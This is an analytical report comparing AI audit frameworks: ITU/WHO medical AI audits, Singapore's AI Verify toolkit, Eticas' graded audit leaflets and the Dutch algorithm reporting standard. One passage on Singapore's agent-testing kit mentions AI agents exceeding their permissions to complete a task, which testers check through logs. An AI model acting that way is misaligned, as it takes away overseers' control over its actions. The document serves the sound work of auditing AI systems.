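Oala and colleagues concluded that medical AI needs detailed tests adapted to each case, within a common procedure. They suggested that experts in the field could choose the alterations. In the 2021 editorial, they called for checklists from which auditors could select the parts relevant to a case, a standard minimum set of tests, and software to produce the report automatically, as Singapore's AI Verify toolkit does. They were already adapting EvalAI, an open-source platform for comparing AI models. Users of their demonstration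 version had to submit a model and complete the questionnaire, and received a standard report card covering both.

By the second round of trials, the group favoured flexibility. ITU's *DEL7.3 Update* (2022) let each audit team change the methods as long as it documented what it did, and add its own sheets to the report card. Teams were to have eight members, with two experts each in AI, medicine, regulation and ethics. Overleaf's *ML4H Auditing LATEX template* has sections for the methods and for what the auditors could not do, with the card attached to summarise the findings. This would have left room for the retinopathy findings. But with this flexibility, two reports may share only the original 57 fields, which have no proper place for test results.

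The teams also had to write a configuration file and a Python script so the platform could repeat their audit automatically. These files are probably more useful than the card for exchange between programs. A script specifies exactly which tests to run and how to calculate the scores, so another auditor can run it on a new version of the model.

### What became of the procedure

The focus group closed on 30 September 2023. Its final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, came out in 2025. The group passed 36 documents to the ITU committee that develops technical standards in this area. They are a starting point for standards, and some are explicitly optional. For example, ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023) is labelled as informative, with no mandatory provisions.

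The software remained a proof of concept. Nine of the group's medical teams took part in the later trial audits, and ITU says this work helped them describe their datasets in a more standard way. The eye disease team drafted an audit checklist and practised on the platform with a text task. According to ITU's final report, the team had not yet run a model on images there or obtained a test set unseen by developers.

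The Global Initiative on AI for Health has taken over the group's work. ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched it in July 2023, and WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* lists a second meeting in Singapore in March 2025. The initiative renamed the software effort Open Code Infrastructure, according to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*. Its plans go well beyond auditing and include AI health programmes in 12 to 18 countries in a first phase. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) cites the 2021 editorial as related work on the need for rigorous audits in healthcare.

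The focus group did not address large language models because they became popular only shortly before it closed. Much of its questionnaire is written for models that assign patients or images to fixed classes. For example, one question requires a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each class for another. A developer could fill in this table for a retinopathy classifier, but not for a chatbot that gives medical advice in free text, because the chatbot has no fixed classes.

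## Singapore's AI Verify toolkit

AI Verify is free software from Singapore that automatically combines test results and checklist answers into one report. The engineers in the ITU and WHO trials had to do this by hand, on a report card with no proper place for test results. Two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched a basic version in May 2022, and the code has been public since June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now runs the project.

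The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* arranges the software's criteria in four layers: principles, outcomes, processes and evidence. For example, one desired outcome under the principle of transparency is that users know the system's purpose and limits. One process for achieving this is writing a policy on communicating with consumers, and the policy document is the evidence. A process check records whether the company has carried out such a process and can document it.

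### Eleven principles, three with tests

The toolkit has 85 process checks in 11 checklists, one for each principle. Its standard report templates include technical tests for only three principles, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. The last column of this table gives the number of checks in the current framework, which the foundation has revised since building the toolkit's checklists.

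| Principle | Test in standard templates | Checks in toolkit | Checks in current framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No | 8 | 15 |
| Explainability | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | No | 15 | 10 |
| Safety | No | 9 | 17 |
| Security | No | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | Yes | 7 | 10 |
| Fairness | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| Data governance | No | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability | No | 8 | 14 |
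| Human agency and oversight | No | 8 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | No | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 3 principles | 85 | 106 |

Only 18 of the toolkit's 85 checks fall under principles that have a test. The other 67 rely on documents and on what the company declares about them. A company can mark all 14 security checks as met without anyone trying to break into the system. One repeatability check concerns whether the model gives the same output for the same input. The toolkit already has the model and the data, so it could presumably test this itself, but the check only requires documents showing that the company tested it.

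### From template to report

The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* uses sample files for a model that predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan. An audit of this model has six steps:

1. The auditor creates a project and chooses a template, in this case the one for classification models. The template fixes the report's layout and therefore which tests and checklists it needs.
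2. The auditor uploads the model and a test dataset that includes the correct answers. The toolkit accepts several common kinds of model that work on tables or images. Its tests are "black-box", which means that they look at the model's inputs and outputs and not at its inner workings.
3. The auditor runs the three tests. For the fairness test, someone has to name the sensitive features, such as gender, and answer the questions in a decision tree that helps to choose a fairness metric.
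4. Someone at the company completes the checklists, in the software or in an Excel file that they import afterwards. The possible answers are "Yes", "No" and "Not Applicable".
5. For each "Yes", the person can describe how the company carried out the process or documented the evidence. A "No" or "Not Applicable" calls for a reason.
6. The auditor selects the model, test results, checklists and fairness choices to include. The software generates a web report, which the auditor can save as a PDF.

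A "Yes" answer is supposed to mean that documentary evidence exists. But under the instructions in the AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, the company describes the evidence in writing rather than uploading the documents, so anyone who wants to check a "Yes" has to ask the company for them. External auditors, who are among the framework's intended users, could do so, but a company can also complete the whole report by itself.

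The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* presents it as an advantage that developers can run the tests while compliance staff complete the checklists. Working in parallel saves time, but the two groups may then describe the same system without checking that their accounts agree.

### How results get into a report

The toolkit stores test results separately from reports. When an auditor runs a test from the command line, the software writes a folder containing a JSON file named `results.json` and any images. The auditor compresses the folder and uploads it to the web portal. If the auditor runs the test in the portal instead, the portal saves the results directly. An auditor could therefore run the fairness test once and use the result in both a full report for the company's board and a shorter one for customers.

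According to the AI Verify Foundation's *File structure*, every test also has its own schema for results, and the software validates each result against it. This checks the form of a result, not whether the result is correct.

The charts and text come from display components called widgets. The AI Verify Foundation's *Widget* describes two files for each one. A JSON file lists the tests and forms that the widget depends on, and a second file mixes text with code that fetches the data. Suppose, in simplified form, that the fairness test has stored this result:

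```json
{"metric": "False Discovery Rate", "class": 0, "gap": 0.04}
```

A widget might contain the sentence "For Class 0, the gap between the two groups is", followed by an instruction to insert the value of `gap`. The same value could also set the length of a bar in a chart. Outside developers can add their own tests, forms, widgets and templates as plugins.

This makes reports consistent, since the same result always produces the same text. But a widget can comment only on what its developer foresaw. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), a 71-page dummy report on a credit-risk model at an invented company, has two good examples.

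The robustness test alters the inputs in ways meant to change the model's predictions. In the sample, accuracy falls from 50% to 26%, and the report warns that the model may not be robust. It does not mention that 50% was already no better than tossing a coin. (The 26% is also no estimate of how the model would cope with everyday errors in the data, because the software chooses alterations that mislead it.)

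The explainability test estimates how much each input feature contributes to the predictions. In the sample, a lender's model uses eight features, including age, gender and race. The standard text suggests that the company consider sharing these factors with its stakeholders, though a human auditor would probably first ask why the model uses race.

Widgets can also retrieve a test's start time and settings, and the names, sizes and formats of the model and dataset. The documented fields for models and datasets do not include a hash. If developers replace the model with another file of the same name, an old test result could appear in a report on the new model, and the reader would be unlikely to notice.

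The stored JSON results are more useful than the PDF for exchange between programs. But each test defines its own fields, so a bank that receives the files would need software that supports every test's schema.

### When the fairness test and the checklist disagree

The person who filled in the sample's fairness checklist repeated "Yes", "No" and "Not Applicable" in order, so the answers contain no information about real companies, but they show how the report handles conflicting evidence.

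The fairness test compares two gender groups on two metrics. The first is the false discovery rate, which is, among the people the model puts in a class, the share who do not belong there. It differs between the groups by 0.04 for one class and 0.01 for the other. The second metric, negative predictive value, differs by 0.006 and 0.026. The largest gap is four percentage points, which looks reassuring.

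The checklist looks worse, with four checks marked "Yes", three "No" and three "Not Applicable". According to the "No" answers, the company does not track its fairness metrics over the system's lifetime, has not consulted affected communities on what fairness should mean, and does not watch for breaches of its fairness limits after launch.

The report warns on the checklist page that these gaps in process may lead to discriminatory outcomes. On the test pages that follow, it recommends no further action if the company considers the differences between the groups negligible and acceptable. The report doesn't explain how these two passages fit together. They are compatible because a model can treat two groups similarly on one dataset while its owner has no way of noticing if that changes.

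Another conflict, over how fairness metrics are selected, is harder to reconcile. According to the test page, the metrics come from the choices made in the fairness decision tree. But in the checklist, the check on having a strategy to select fairness metrics is marked "Not Applicable", even though the suggested way to meet it is to consider using such a tree. The software stores both answers as data, so a simple rule could flag the contradiction, but the sample report contains no such warning.

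The sample report's test results are also inconsistent. The false discovery rate chart's scale stops at 0.3 or lower, so at most 30% of the predictions in either class were wrong and the model's accuracy must be at least 70%, but the robustness page lists it as 50%. The tests may have used different samples, or the figures may be placeholders. The report does not include an explanation.

The summary also groups "No" and "Not Applicable" answers together in its list of six fairness criteria that the company "did not implement" fully. Three of the six have "Not Applicable" answers but no "No" answers. A company that correctly marks a check as irrelevant therefore appears to have neglected it, although the chart beside the list counts the two answers separately.

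### The missing verdict

The sample's overall summary lists 32 checks marked "Yes", 29 marked "No" and 24 marked "Not Applicable", and gives no overall pass or fail. It also states that all three tests were "successfully run", which means only that the software completed them. A hurried reader could easily think the model passed, even though its accuracy fell by almost half in one test.

There are good reasons to leave out a verdict. A gap of four percentage points may be acceptable in a system that recommends films but not in one that decides on loans. The companies consulted on the framework included a bank, an airline and a technology firm, and no single threshold would suit them all. A company that runs the toolkit itself would also be deciding whether its own system passed. An overall score can hide a serious failure, as the ICO's averaged colour ratings do. The World Privacy Forum's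 *Risky Analysis* also found that some AI governance tools include unsuitable measurement methods, and a pass mark would give tests based on such methods more authority than they deserve.

The argument against this approach is that readers want to know whether the system is good enough, and the report leaves that judgment to the company, which has an interest in the answer. If two lenders both measured a gap of 0.04, one could accept it while the other rebuilt its model. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires an overall outcome for a similar reason, and some audit checklists use letter grades. The toolkit also isn't entirely neutral, since its text on robustness describes the drop in accuracy as large without stating what size would be small.

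Leaving out an overall verdict seems right for a self-assessment, because a total of 85 unweighted answers would be meaningless. The lack of a criterion for each test is harder to defend. The company could declare before the fairness test how large a gap it would accept, and the report could print that limit next to the result. Readers could then see whether the result was within the limit, and dispute the limit if they disagreed with it.

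### Generative AI and international standards

In May 2025 the foundation extended the framework to generative AI. The current version has 106 checks, though the toolkit's guides still describe 85. Safety has grown from 9 checks to 17 and accountability from 8 to 14, while fairness has shrunk from 10 to 6. A count of "Yes" answers therefore means little without the checklist version, and readers can't compare older and newer reports by their totals.

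The toolkit's tests are for traditional models, such as the credit-risk classifier. For generative AI, the AI Verify Foundation offers a separate program that records the process checks and produces a summary report. It also has a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for testing large language models. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes Moonshot as integrated with a "Starter Kit" of testing guidance.

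IMDA released a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models in January 2026 and another for AI agents in October (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Agents carry out tasks with little supervision, so the newer kit covers how an agent reached its result as well as whether the result was right. Testers examine logs to see which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions, because an accuracy score would not show that an agent had exceeded its permissions to complete a task.

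The foundation has mapped the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. It has also mapped the framework to NIST's AI risk framework, NIST's supplement on generative AI, and the code of conduct for advanced AI from the G7's Hiroshima Process. These mappings let a company reuse evidence from one framework for another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* (2024) matches NIST's requirement for effective risk policies across an organisation with particular AI Verify checks, including one on data quality. Meeting that check helps satisfy the NIST requirement but is not enough alone, because the requirement is much broader. The crosswalk refers to checks by number, so a revision of the checklists can make it out of date.

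Singapore is also trying to turn its methods into an international standard. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the proposal builds on the AI Verify toolkit and the starter kit and should make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

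### Evidence of use

There is little evidence about the toolkit itself. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* includes testimonials from Dell, Singapore Airlines and the recruitment software company X0PA, which praise the toolkit in general terms. The airline calls it a good starting point for self-assessment.

The numbers are firmer for a related project, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025. It paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were already using generative AI, in ten industries including finance and healthcare, according to TechNode Global. The pilot shows that companies will let outsiders test systems in real use. Its lessons went into the starter kit for language model applications, but it did not test the AI Verify toolkit.

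Singapore has since begun to accredit outside testers. In October 2026 IMDA announced the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Assessors examine each firm's technical competence, track record and finances. The AI Verify Foundation cautions that accreditation covers a firm's competence within a documented scope and does not guarantee that the systems the firm tests are completely safe.

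## A European audit checklist and its letter grades

Singapore's AI Verify toolkit reports its results without an overall verdict, but the audit organisation Eticas has drafted a label that grades AI systems from A to E, much as food and appliance labels do. The idea comes from a checklist and two short proposals that Gemma Galdon Clavell wrote for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's national data protection authorities work together.

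### Expert work, not official guidance

Galdon Clavell wrote the *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023) under the Support Pool of Experts (SPE), a programme through which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) hires outside specialists. The Spanish data protection authority proposed the project, partly to gain tools for inspecting AI systems, according to the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts* (2024). Galdon Clavell submitted the checklist in January 2023, and the EDPB published the project on 27 June 2024.

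The checklist is commissioned expert work and binds nobody. The EDPB states on its project page, *AI Auditing*, that it did not produce the document and that the views in it are the author's. The board also doesn't guarantee the checklist's accuracy, and it repeated that disclaimer for all its published expert projects in *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025* (2026). In *EDPB Checklist for AI Auditing and GDPR*, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran still mistakenly describes the checklist as guidance that the board published for organisations.

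It is hard to tell how much the authorities use the checklist. About 50 experts from 24 authorities met in Brussels in October 2025 to share AI auditing practices, but the EDPB's short account of the meeting doesn't mention the checklist.

### From documents to bias tests

The checklist divides the life of a machine-learning system into three stages. Pre-processing covers training the algorithm, including choosing the data. In-processing covers running the model to turn inputs into predictions. Post-processing covers using those predictions to make decisions about people. Galdon Clavell focuses the audit mostly on pre-processing and post-processing, because a highly accurate model can still do harm once an organisation uses it.

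The audit begins with a model card, a short description of the system's purpose, data, methods and measured performance. The auditor also checks for eight kinds of document, including a data protection impact assessment, data-sharing agreements and an ethics approval, and records a link to each one or a justification for its absence. The next step is a system map, which shows how the model fits into the wider product and the decisions people make with it.

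The checklist then has about 150 questions, grouped under articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One is whether the organisation weighed the AI system against other options with people's rights in mind. Another is whether it knows and has analysed the model's rates of false positives and false negatives. Auditors have to look for evidence on each question, so a bare "yes" is not enough. But most questions are about whether someone has documented, defined or analysed something, so an organisation can still answer yes when the false negative rate it analysed is very high.

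The bias tests look at results. Galdon Clavell lists eight "moments" at which bias can enter, from the collection of data about the world to the effect of decisions on it. An inspector may not have time for all eight, so she sets a minimum: define the protected groups, compare the system's output with a benchmark, examine the training data, and calculate fairness metrics. She suggests starting with two metrics that compare how often something happens in two groups:

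risk difference = p1 − p2

risk ratio = p1 / p2

If hiring software shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men, the risk difference is −10 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.75. That ratio would fall outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that the engineers in the ITU and WHO trials accepted for error rates. The checklist itself sets no threshold. An auditor who finds a discrepancy discusses it with the developers and investigates further.

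Auditors can also add an adversarial audit, which collects data on the system's effects from outside, for example by creating fake profiles, scraping a website or interviewing users. Galdon Clavell strongly recommends this for high-risk systems. It lets auditors check whether the company's earlier answers were complete and accurate.

The audit produces an internal report with problems and remedies, a public report, and periodic follow-up reports. To pass, a system must address impact, proportionality, participation and recourse for the people affected, but there is no rule for deciding from the 150 answers whether it passes.

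### Two proposals for the public

The companion *Proposal for AI leaflets* (2024) bases its format on the leaflet in a box of medicine. The AI leaflet has almost the same fields as the model card, including intended and excluded uses, data sources, error rates and ways to appeal. Galdon Clavell wants it to be accessible to the public, but she also says its information is intended for a "tech-savvy" audience. She recommends consulting experts and piloting the leaflet with industry before finalising its terms.

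In the *Proposal for Algo-scores* (2024), she suggests a letter score for everyone else. She prefers the EU's energy label for appliances and rejects the method behind Nutri-Score, a food label with grades from A to E, because it lets good ingredients such as fibre partly offset bad ones such as sugar. In an audit, the same method would let good paperwork partly offset discrimination, which few people would accept.

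A fridge's energy grade is based on measured electricity use, but AI has no agreed equivalent unit. Galdon Clavell therefore bases the letter on whether an organisation has completed certain tasks and documents, such as bias audits, red teaming and incident reporting. An organisation can also earn up to three plus signs for extra effort, such as independent verification. She doesn't specify how many tasks earn which letter, and a company could presumably raise its grade by running a fairness test even if its system failed the test.

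### Severity scores and grading rules

Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), a working draft dated 12 March, cites the leaflet proposal as its background but grades what auditors find. It gives each system a separate grade for fairness, reliability, privacy and confidentiality, security and misuse, and governance. Eticas' own list of AI risks also includes environmental impact and transparency, but the leaflet grades neither.

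Auditors carry out several checks in each dimension and give each check a severity from 0 (best) to 5 (worst). There are three kinds of score:

- Metric-based scores come from tests, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are factually accurate.
- Evidence-based scores come from facts that the auditor verifies and counts, such as the percentage of required documentation fields that are present.
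- Judgment-based scores come from the auditor's opinion, for example on whether a plan for handling incidents is adequate for the level of risk.

A test result well above its threshold gets a severity of 0 or 1, a result near the threshold gets 2 or 3, and one well below gets 4 or 5. The draft has no equivalent conversion for document counts or judgements, so auditors have to decide how many missing fields warrant a severity of 4.

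The auditor then goes through five rules in order, and the first that matches determines the grade. A majority here means at least half of the checks.

| Order | Condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any score of 5, and a majority of checks at 3 or more | E (systemic failure) |
| 2 | Any score of 5, or a majority of checks at 4 or more | D (critical issues) |
| 3 | Any score of 4, or a majority of checks at 3 or more | C (moderate issues) |
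| 4 | No score above 2, and fewer than half of checks at 2 or more | A (no significant issues) |
| 5 | All remaining cases: no score above 3, and fewer than half of checks at 3 or more | B (minor issues) |

For systems built on large language models, the audit covers only the deployed system, so these rules give the final grade for each dimension. For automated decision-making systems, such as software that scores loan applications, auditors grade each of the three stages and then combine the grades using a conservative average, which is the mean rounded towards the worse grade. Under a floor rule, if any stage has a D or an E, the overall grade for that dimension can't be better than C.

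### A good test and a weak document check

Suppose an auditor grades the reliability of the council's housing-benefit chatbot on three checks. Its accuracy of 94% is comfortably above the threshold, for a severity of 1. Most of the required documentation is missing, which the auditor scores as 4. The auditor considers the council's process for correcting wrong answers middling and gives it a 2. The plain average is:

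(1 + 4 + 2) / 3 = 2.33

Under the draft's rules, the grade is C because one check scored 4. It isn't D or E because no check scored 5 and only one of the three scored 4 or more.

A second chatbot with scores of 2, 2 and 3 also averages 2.33, but it gets a B because it has no score of 4 and only one check at 3. Counting checks this way keeps a serious weakness visible, unlike the ICO's averaged colour ratings. Eticas gives this reason for the method in a May 2026 revision, using the example of a dimension with one 5 and three 1s. That dimension would get a D, although its average is 2.0 (mistakenly given as 1.4 in the revision).

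The drawback is that small changes can greatly affect the grade. If the council had no documentation and scored 5, reliability would drop to D ("critical issues"). If the auditor then raised the middling judgement from 2 to 3, which is a matter of personal opinion, two of the three checks would be at 3 or more and the grade would become E ("systemic failure"). Adding two easy checks that the chatbot passes with a 0 would bring it back to D, so the grade also depends on which checks are chosen.

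The conservative average has a more serious flaw, because it brings back the dilution that the rules for checks avoid. Eticas illustrates the method with an imaginary system whose fairness gets a B for training data, a C for model evaluation and a D in production. Counting A as 1 and E as 5, the mean is 3, or C. But consider a system with an A, an A and then an E in production:

(1 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2.33, which rounds to 3, or C

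A systemic failure in real use can therefore get an overall grade that means "moderate issues". The floor rule doesn't prevent this, because it permits a C. With three stages, the rule changes the result only when the grades are two As and a D, lowering the overall grade from B to C. The leaflet shows the stage grades under the overall grade, so a careful reader would see the E. A better rule would keep the overall grade within one letter of the worst stage.

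### From tagged fields to a leaflet

The leaflet contains nothing that isn't already in the audit report. In the report template, Eticas tags each field as exported or internal. The exported fields include the grades, the main test results, the audit's date and scope, and a plain-language summary of each dimension. Detailed findings, evidence and recommendations are internal. Here is an invented and simplified extract for the council's chatbot:

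```yaml
reliability:
  grade:          {tag: exp, value: C}
  summary:        {tag: exp, value: "Answers are accurate, but records are poor."}
  evidence:       {tag: int, value: "9 of 30 required fields present"}
  recommendation: {tag: int, value: "Log the language of each test question."}
```

A program copies only the two fields marked `exp` into the leaflet. Nobody makes a new judgement at this step, so a marketing department can't soften the summary, but any mistake in the report also ends up in the leaflet. Eticas has shown that this works for at least one file by automatically generating a leaflet from a made-up audit report on Wiselook, a tool for assessing job candidates.

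The same fields make results easier to exchange. For example, a program could collect the fairness grades from a hundred reports. Eticas also publishes a machine-readable vocabulary of risks, which gives each published category a fixed identifier. It does not publish the subcategories, which are the most detailed level.

A layperson who reads the extract doesn't learn the full reason for the grade. The summary mentions poor records, but only the internal evidence shows that 21 of 30 fields were missing. Anyone who wants the full report has to get it from the auditor.

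### Do the grades help?

The best argument for grades is that they make systems easier to compare. A council choosing between three chatbots can read fifteen letters in a minute, but it would struggle to compare three sets of 150 answers. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that without shared foundations, clients can't compare audit services and regulators can't judge their consistency. Grades also force auditors to commit to a judgment that readers can dispute.

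However, the grades count a severity of 3 for missing documents as much as a 3 for inaccurate answers, and Eticas has not shown that the two are equally bad. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures a similar problem in a model that grades how independent audits are, based on three underlying ratings. The grade explained 77% of the variation in worst-case assurance, but assurance ranged from 0% to 51.6% among cases with the same grade. When two cases had different grades, the one with the better grade had lower assurance 5.4% of the time. The paper therefore requires auditors to publish the three ratings along with the grade. Eticas' sample leaflets show a few core test results but not the severity of each check.

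A letter grade can also make weak evidence look strong, so the May revision by Eticas requires leaflets for language-model systems to state how much testing the auditor did. It also requires auditors to repeat any test whose results vary and to record the worst run. This guards against a lucky result, but an auditor who does 20 runs is more likely to get a bad result than one who does three, so more thorough testing could lower a system's grade.

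Grades can also hide gaps in what auditors tested. In December 2025 auditors examined Career Scoops, a career-guidance chatbot for schools. They found that its tone was equally positive across gender, age and location, but they did not compare the careers it recommended to each group. Parents could not tell from a good fairness grade based on tone whether the chatbot steers girls towards nursing. Eticas acknowledges this gap and proposes testing the chatbot with student profiles that differ only in gender or race.

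Eticas' published drafts don't mention testing the leaflet on readers, and its sample leaflets all use invented data. Testing would probably reveal problems quickly. One Eticas sample lists a "Manipulation rate" of 98%, which sounds alarming but means that 98% of outputs were free of undue persuasion. The reliability summary in the Wiselook leaflet includes "ICC = 0.91", a measure of consistency that Eticas doesn't explain there.

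Food labels have had this kind of scrutiny. In *Making front of pack nutrition labelling work for consumers* (2025), the British consumer organisation Which? studied how shoppers notice and use existing labels, then compared alternatives including Nutri-Score. Eticas could similarly show people a leaflet with an overall C and an E for production, and ask whether they would let the system it describes decide on their loan.

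## The Dutch government's reporting standard

The Dutch interior ministry has designed a file format that keeps test results and questionnaire answers about an algorithm in one YAML record. The format is meant for storing this evidence and passing it between programs, and unlike the Eticas leaflet, it contains no grades. It belongs to the Algorithm Management Toolkit (AMT), which the ministry's AI Validation Team builds for government bodies. On GitHub, where the ministry uses the name MinBZK, it describes the team as engineers, designers, researchers and product experts at a policy department.

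MinBZK's *AMT Reporting Standard* is an alpha release, version 0.1a14. According to its disclaimer, the standard is "probably suboptimal" and will change significantly.

### Three kinds of card

| Card | What it covers | Top-level fields | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | A whole algorithmic system, including its purpose, owner, legal basis and status under the EU AI Act | 31 | 1 (schema version) |
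| Model card | One model in the system, with its test results | 7 | 2 (licence and model index) |
| Assessment card | One completed questionnaire | 5 | 3 (name, date and contents) |

A system card can contain several model cards and assessment cards. The Dutch government's human-rights impact assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch initials) is a typical questionnaire. Utrecht University developed it for the ministry.

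Test results can go only on a model card, because the system card has no field for them. That works for a model that selects benefit claims for inspection, where testing the model is nearly the same as testing the system. But a chatbot often combines a language model with a search function and filters, and a municipality will want to test the combination. The result then has to go on the language model's card, where a reader could mistake it for a property of the model alone. This is the reverse of the "abstraction error" that Brundage and colleagues describe.

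### Why the team left Hugging Face's format

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models on its website, where a model's page can include a block of YAML metadata for programs to read. MinBZK's *AMT-0002 AMT Reporting Standard*, a record of the team's decision, explains that this format fell short because it held too little detail about metrics and had no place for bias measurements or regulatory assessments. The Dutch standard can attach an accuracy figure to a subgroup, or to the overlap of several subgroups, such as women over 60. It can also store the values behind a chart, such as one showing how much each input feature contributed to a model's predictions.

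The team dropped the Hugging Face fields that make sense only on Hugging Face's website and loosened some others. In the Dutch standard, a result can list several datasets, with links to any repository, whereas Hugging Face accepts only one dataset per result, from its own catalogue. Allowing any link suits a tax office that can't upload citizens' records to a company's website. But if a result lists two datasets and three metrics, a reader can't tell which figure came from which dataset.

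A bigger drawback is that a Dutch card is not valid Hugging Face metadata, so software written for that format may misread it. MinBZK's *AMT-0006 Include EU AI Act into System Card* acknowledges that RegCheck AI, a Hugging Face prototype that checks model cards against the AI Act, may be less reliable on the ministry's modified cards. The standard still takes its metric names from Hugging Face, so someone has to add any missing metric, such as the false positive rate, to Hugging Face's list first.

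### One figure and one answer

Suppose a Dutch municipality runs a housing chatbot in Dutch and Polish. The record below is invented, except for the field names and the assessment's identifier, which appears in the toolkit's instructions.

```yaml
schema_version: "0.1a14"
name: Housing chatbot
models:
  - license:
      license_name: Apache-2.0
    model_index:
      - name: housing-chatbot
        model: file:///models/housing-chatbot
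        results:
          - datasets:
              - type: file:///data/resident-questions
                name: Questions from residents
                revision: "2026-02"
            metrics:
              - type: accuracy
                name: Test accuracy on questions in Polish
                dtype: float
                value: "0.71"
                labels:
                  - name: language
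                    type: feature
                    dtype: string
                    value: pl
assessments:
  - name: IAMA
    urn: urn:nl:aivt:ir:iama:1.0
    date: "2026-03-09"
    contents:
      - question: How accurate must the algorithm be, and is it?
        urn: urn:example:iama:1.0:accuracy
        answer: At least 90% in each language, and it is.
        remarks: The legal adviser asked about Polish.
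        authors:
          - name: A. de Vries
```

The chatbot answered 71% of the Polish questions correctly, but according to the assessment, it answers at least 90% correctly in each language. In a real record, these two statements might be hundreds of lines apart.

The record links the accuracy figure to a model and a particular revision of a dataset. The model card can also include an MD5 hash of the model file, which would reveal an accidental swap that AI Verify's documented fields would miss. It wouldn't rule out a deliberate swap, because a determined forger can make two files with the same MD5 hash. A metric has no field for the date of the test or the number of questions, so a reader can't tell when the test was run or whether the 0.71 accuracy comes from a sample as small as the 36 elderly patients in the retinopathy audit.

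The optional provenance field is only for cards that a program has generated from another file. It records who started the conversion, when, and with what tool, but not who tested the chatbot.

### The task registry and versioned instruments

The codes beginning with `urn` are Uniform Resource Names, which identify a thing without giving its location. The toolkit keeps the things they identify in a task registry, whose purpose, according to MinBZK's *Task Registry*, is to "bridge policy and running code". It uses four terms:

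- A requirement comes from a law, such as the AI Act or the Dutch constitution.
- A measure is optional advice on meeting requirements, and one measure can help with several of them.
- An instrument is a tool such as IAMA or a data protection impact assessment.
- A task is a specific action, such as going through a decision tree to find a system's risk category.

With these identifiers, software can work out what remains to be done. The toolkit's `check-state` command takes a list of instruments and the location of a system card, and shows which tasks are unfinished. Whoever runs the command chooses the instruments, so it won't show if one is missing from the list.

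The identifier for IAMA ends in a version number because instruments change. The ministry published a new version in February 2026, which the Dutch government website Digital Government describes as aligned with the AI Act's rules on fundamental rights assessments. Without a version number, readers couldn't tell whether an older "completed" assessment had covered the new questions. The assessment card also stores the full text of each question, so people can still understand the answers if the registry disappears.

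The Open Source Register, a catalogue of government software, lists a separate registry of instruments. According to the entry *instrument_registry*, this registry holds schemas and content for IAMA and privacy assessments. If the two registries give IAMA different identifiers, a program will need a conversion table to recognise that both refer to the same assessment, a problem that shared vocabularies are meant to prevent.

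### The stored path and included files

The system card also has a place for the system's classification under the AI Act and for the answers that led to it. The government released a decision tool for the Act in January 2025, and the team later adjusted the card to match it. Here is an invented path, in which "Nee" is Dutch for "no":

```yaml
ai_act_profile:
  type: AI-systeem
  risk_group: geen hoog-risico AI
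  decision_tree:
    version: "1.0"
    path:
      - question: "3.1"
        answer: Nee
```

This is close to the record that Tao and colleagues want compliance checkers to export. After a legal change such as the Digital Omnibus, a municipality can search for every system it classified with an outdated tree. But the path contains only the number of each question, so a person needs the right version of the tree to understand it.

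The path is mandatory if the classification came from the decision tree and optional if someone typed it in. A program can't determine from the finished file which of these happened, so a municipality could go through the tree, delete the path and still have a valid card.

Long records can be split across files. Instead of containing a whole model card, the system card can have a line such as `!include chatbot-model.yaml`, and the software inserts that file when it reads the record. MinBZK recommends this for clarity. It also lets the data scientists and the lawyers edit separate files. But `!include` is an addition to ordinary YAML, so a program needs extra code to process it. The line also has no hash of the included file, so the system card does not change when someone edits that file. The team planned for the toolkit to save cards in a version-control system such as Git, which would record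 these edits.

### What the schema lets through

Because only one of its 31 fields is required, this is a complete system card:

```yaml
schema_version: "0.1a14"
```

This is sensible because the toolkit also covers simple algorithms that involve no AI, which have no models to describe, and because a team at the start of a project won't know most of the answers yet. But it also means that a reader can learn almost nothing about how complete a record is from the fact that it passes schema validation. The requirements for the model card are odder. The card must state a licence and the model's location but need not contain any test results. A municipality that buys a closed chatbot may have access to neither the model file nor its location, yet it needs a model card to record its own tests.

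The standard stores the value of a metric as text and names its type in a separate field, `dtype`, so one field can hold whole numbers, decimals or anything else. However, a schema that requires only text will accept "0.71", "71%", "good" and the Dutch way of writing the decimal, "0,71". A program that compares a hundred municipalities would have to clean up the figures first. The standard stores the values of a bar chart as real numbers, so the team could have done the same for accuracy.

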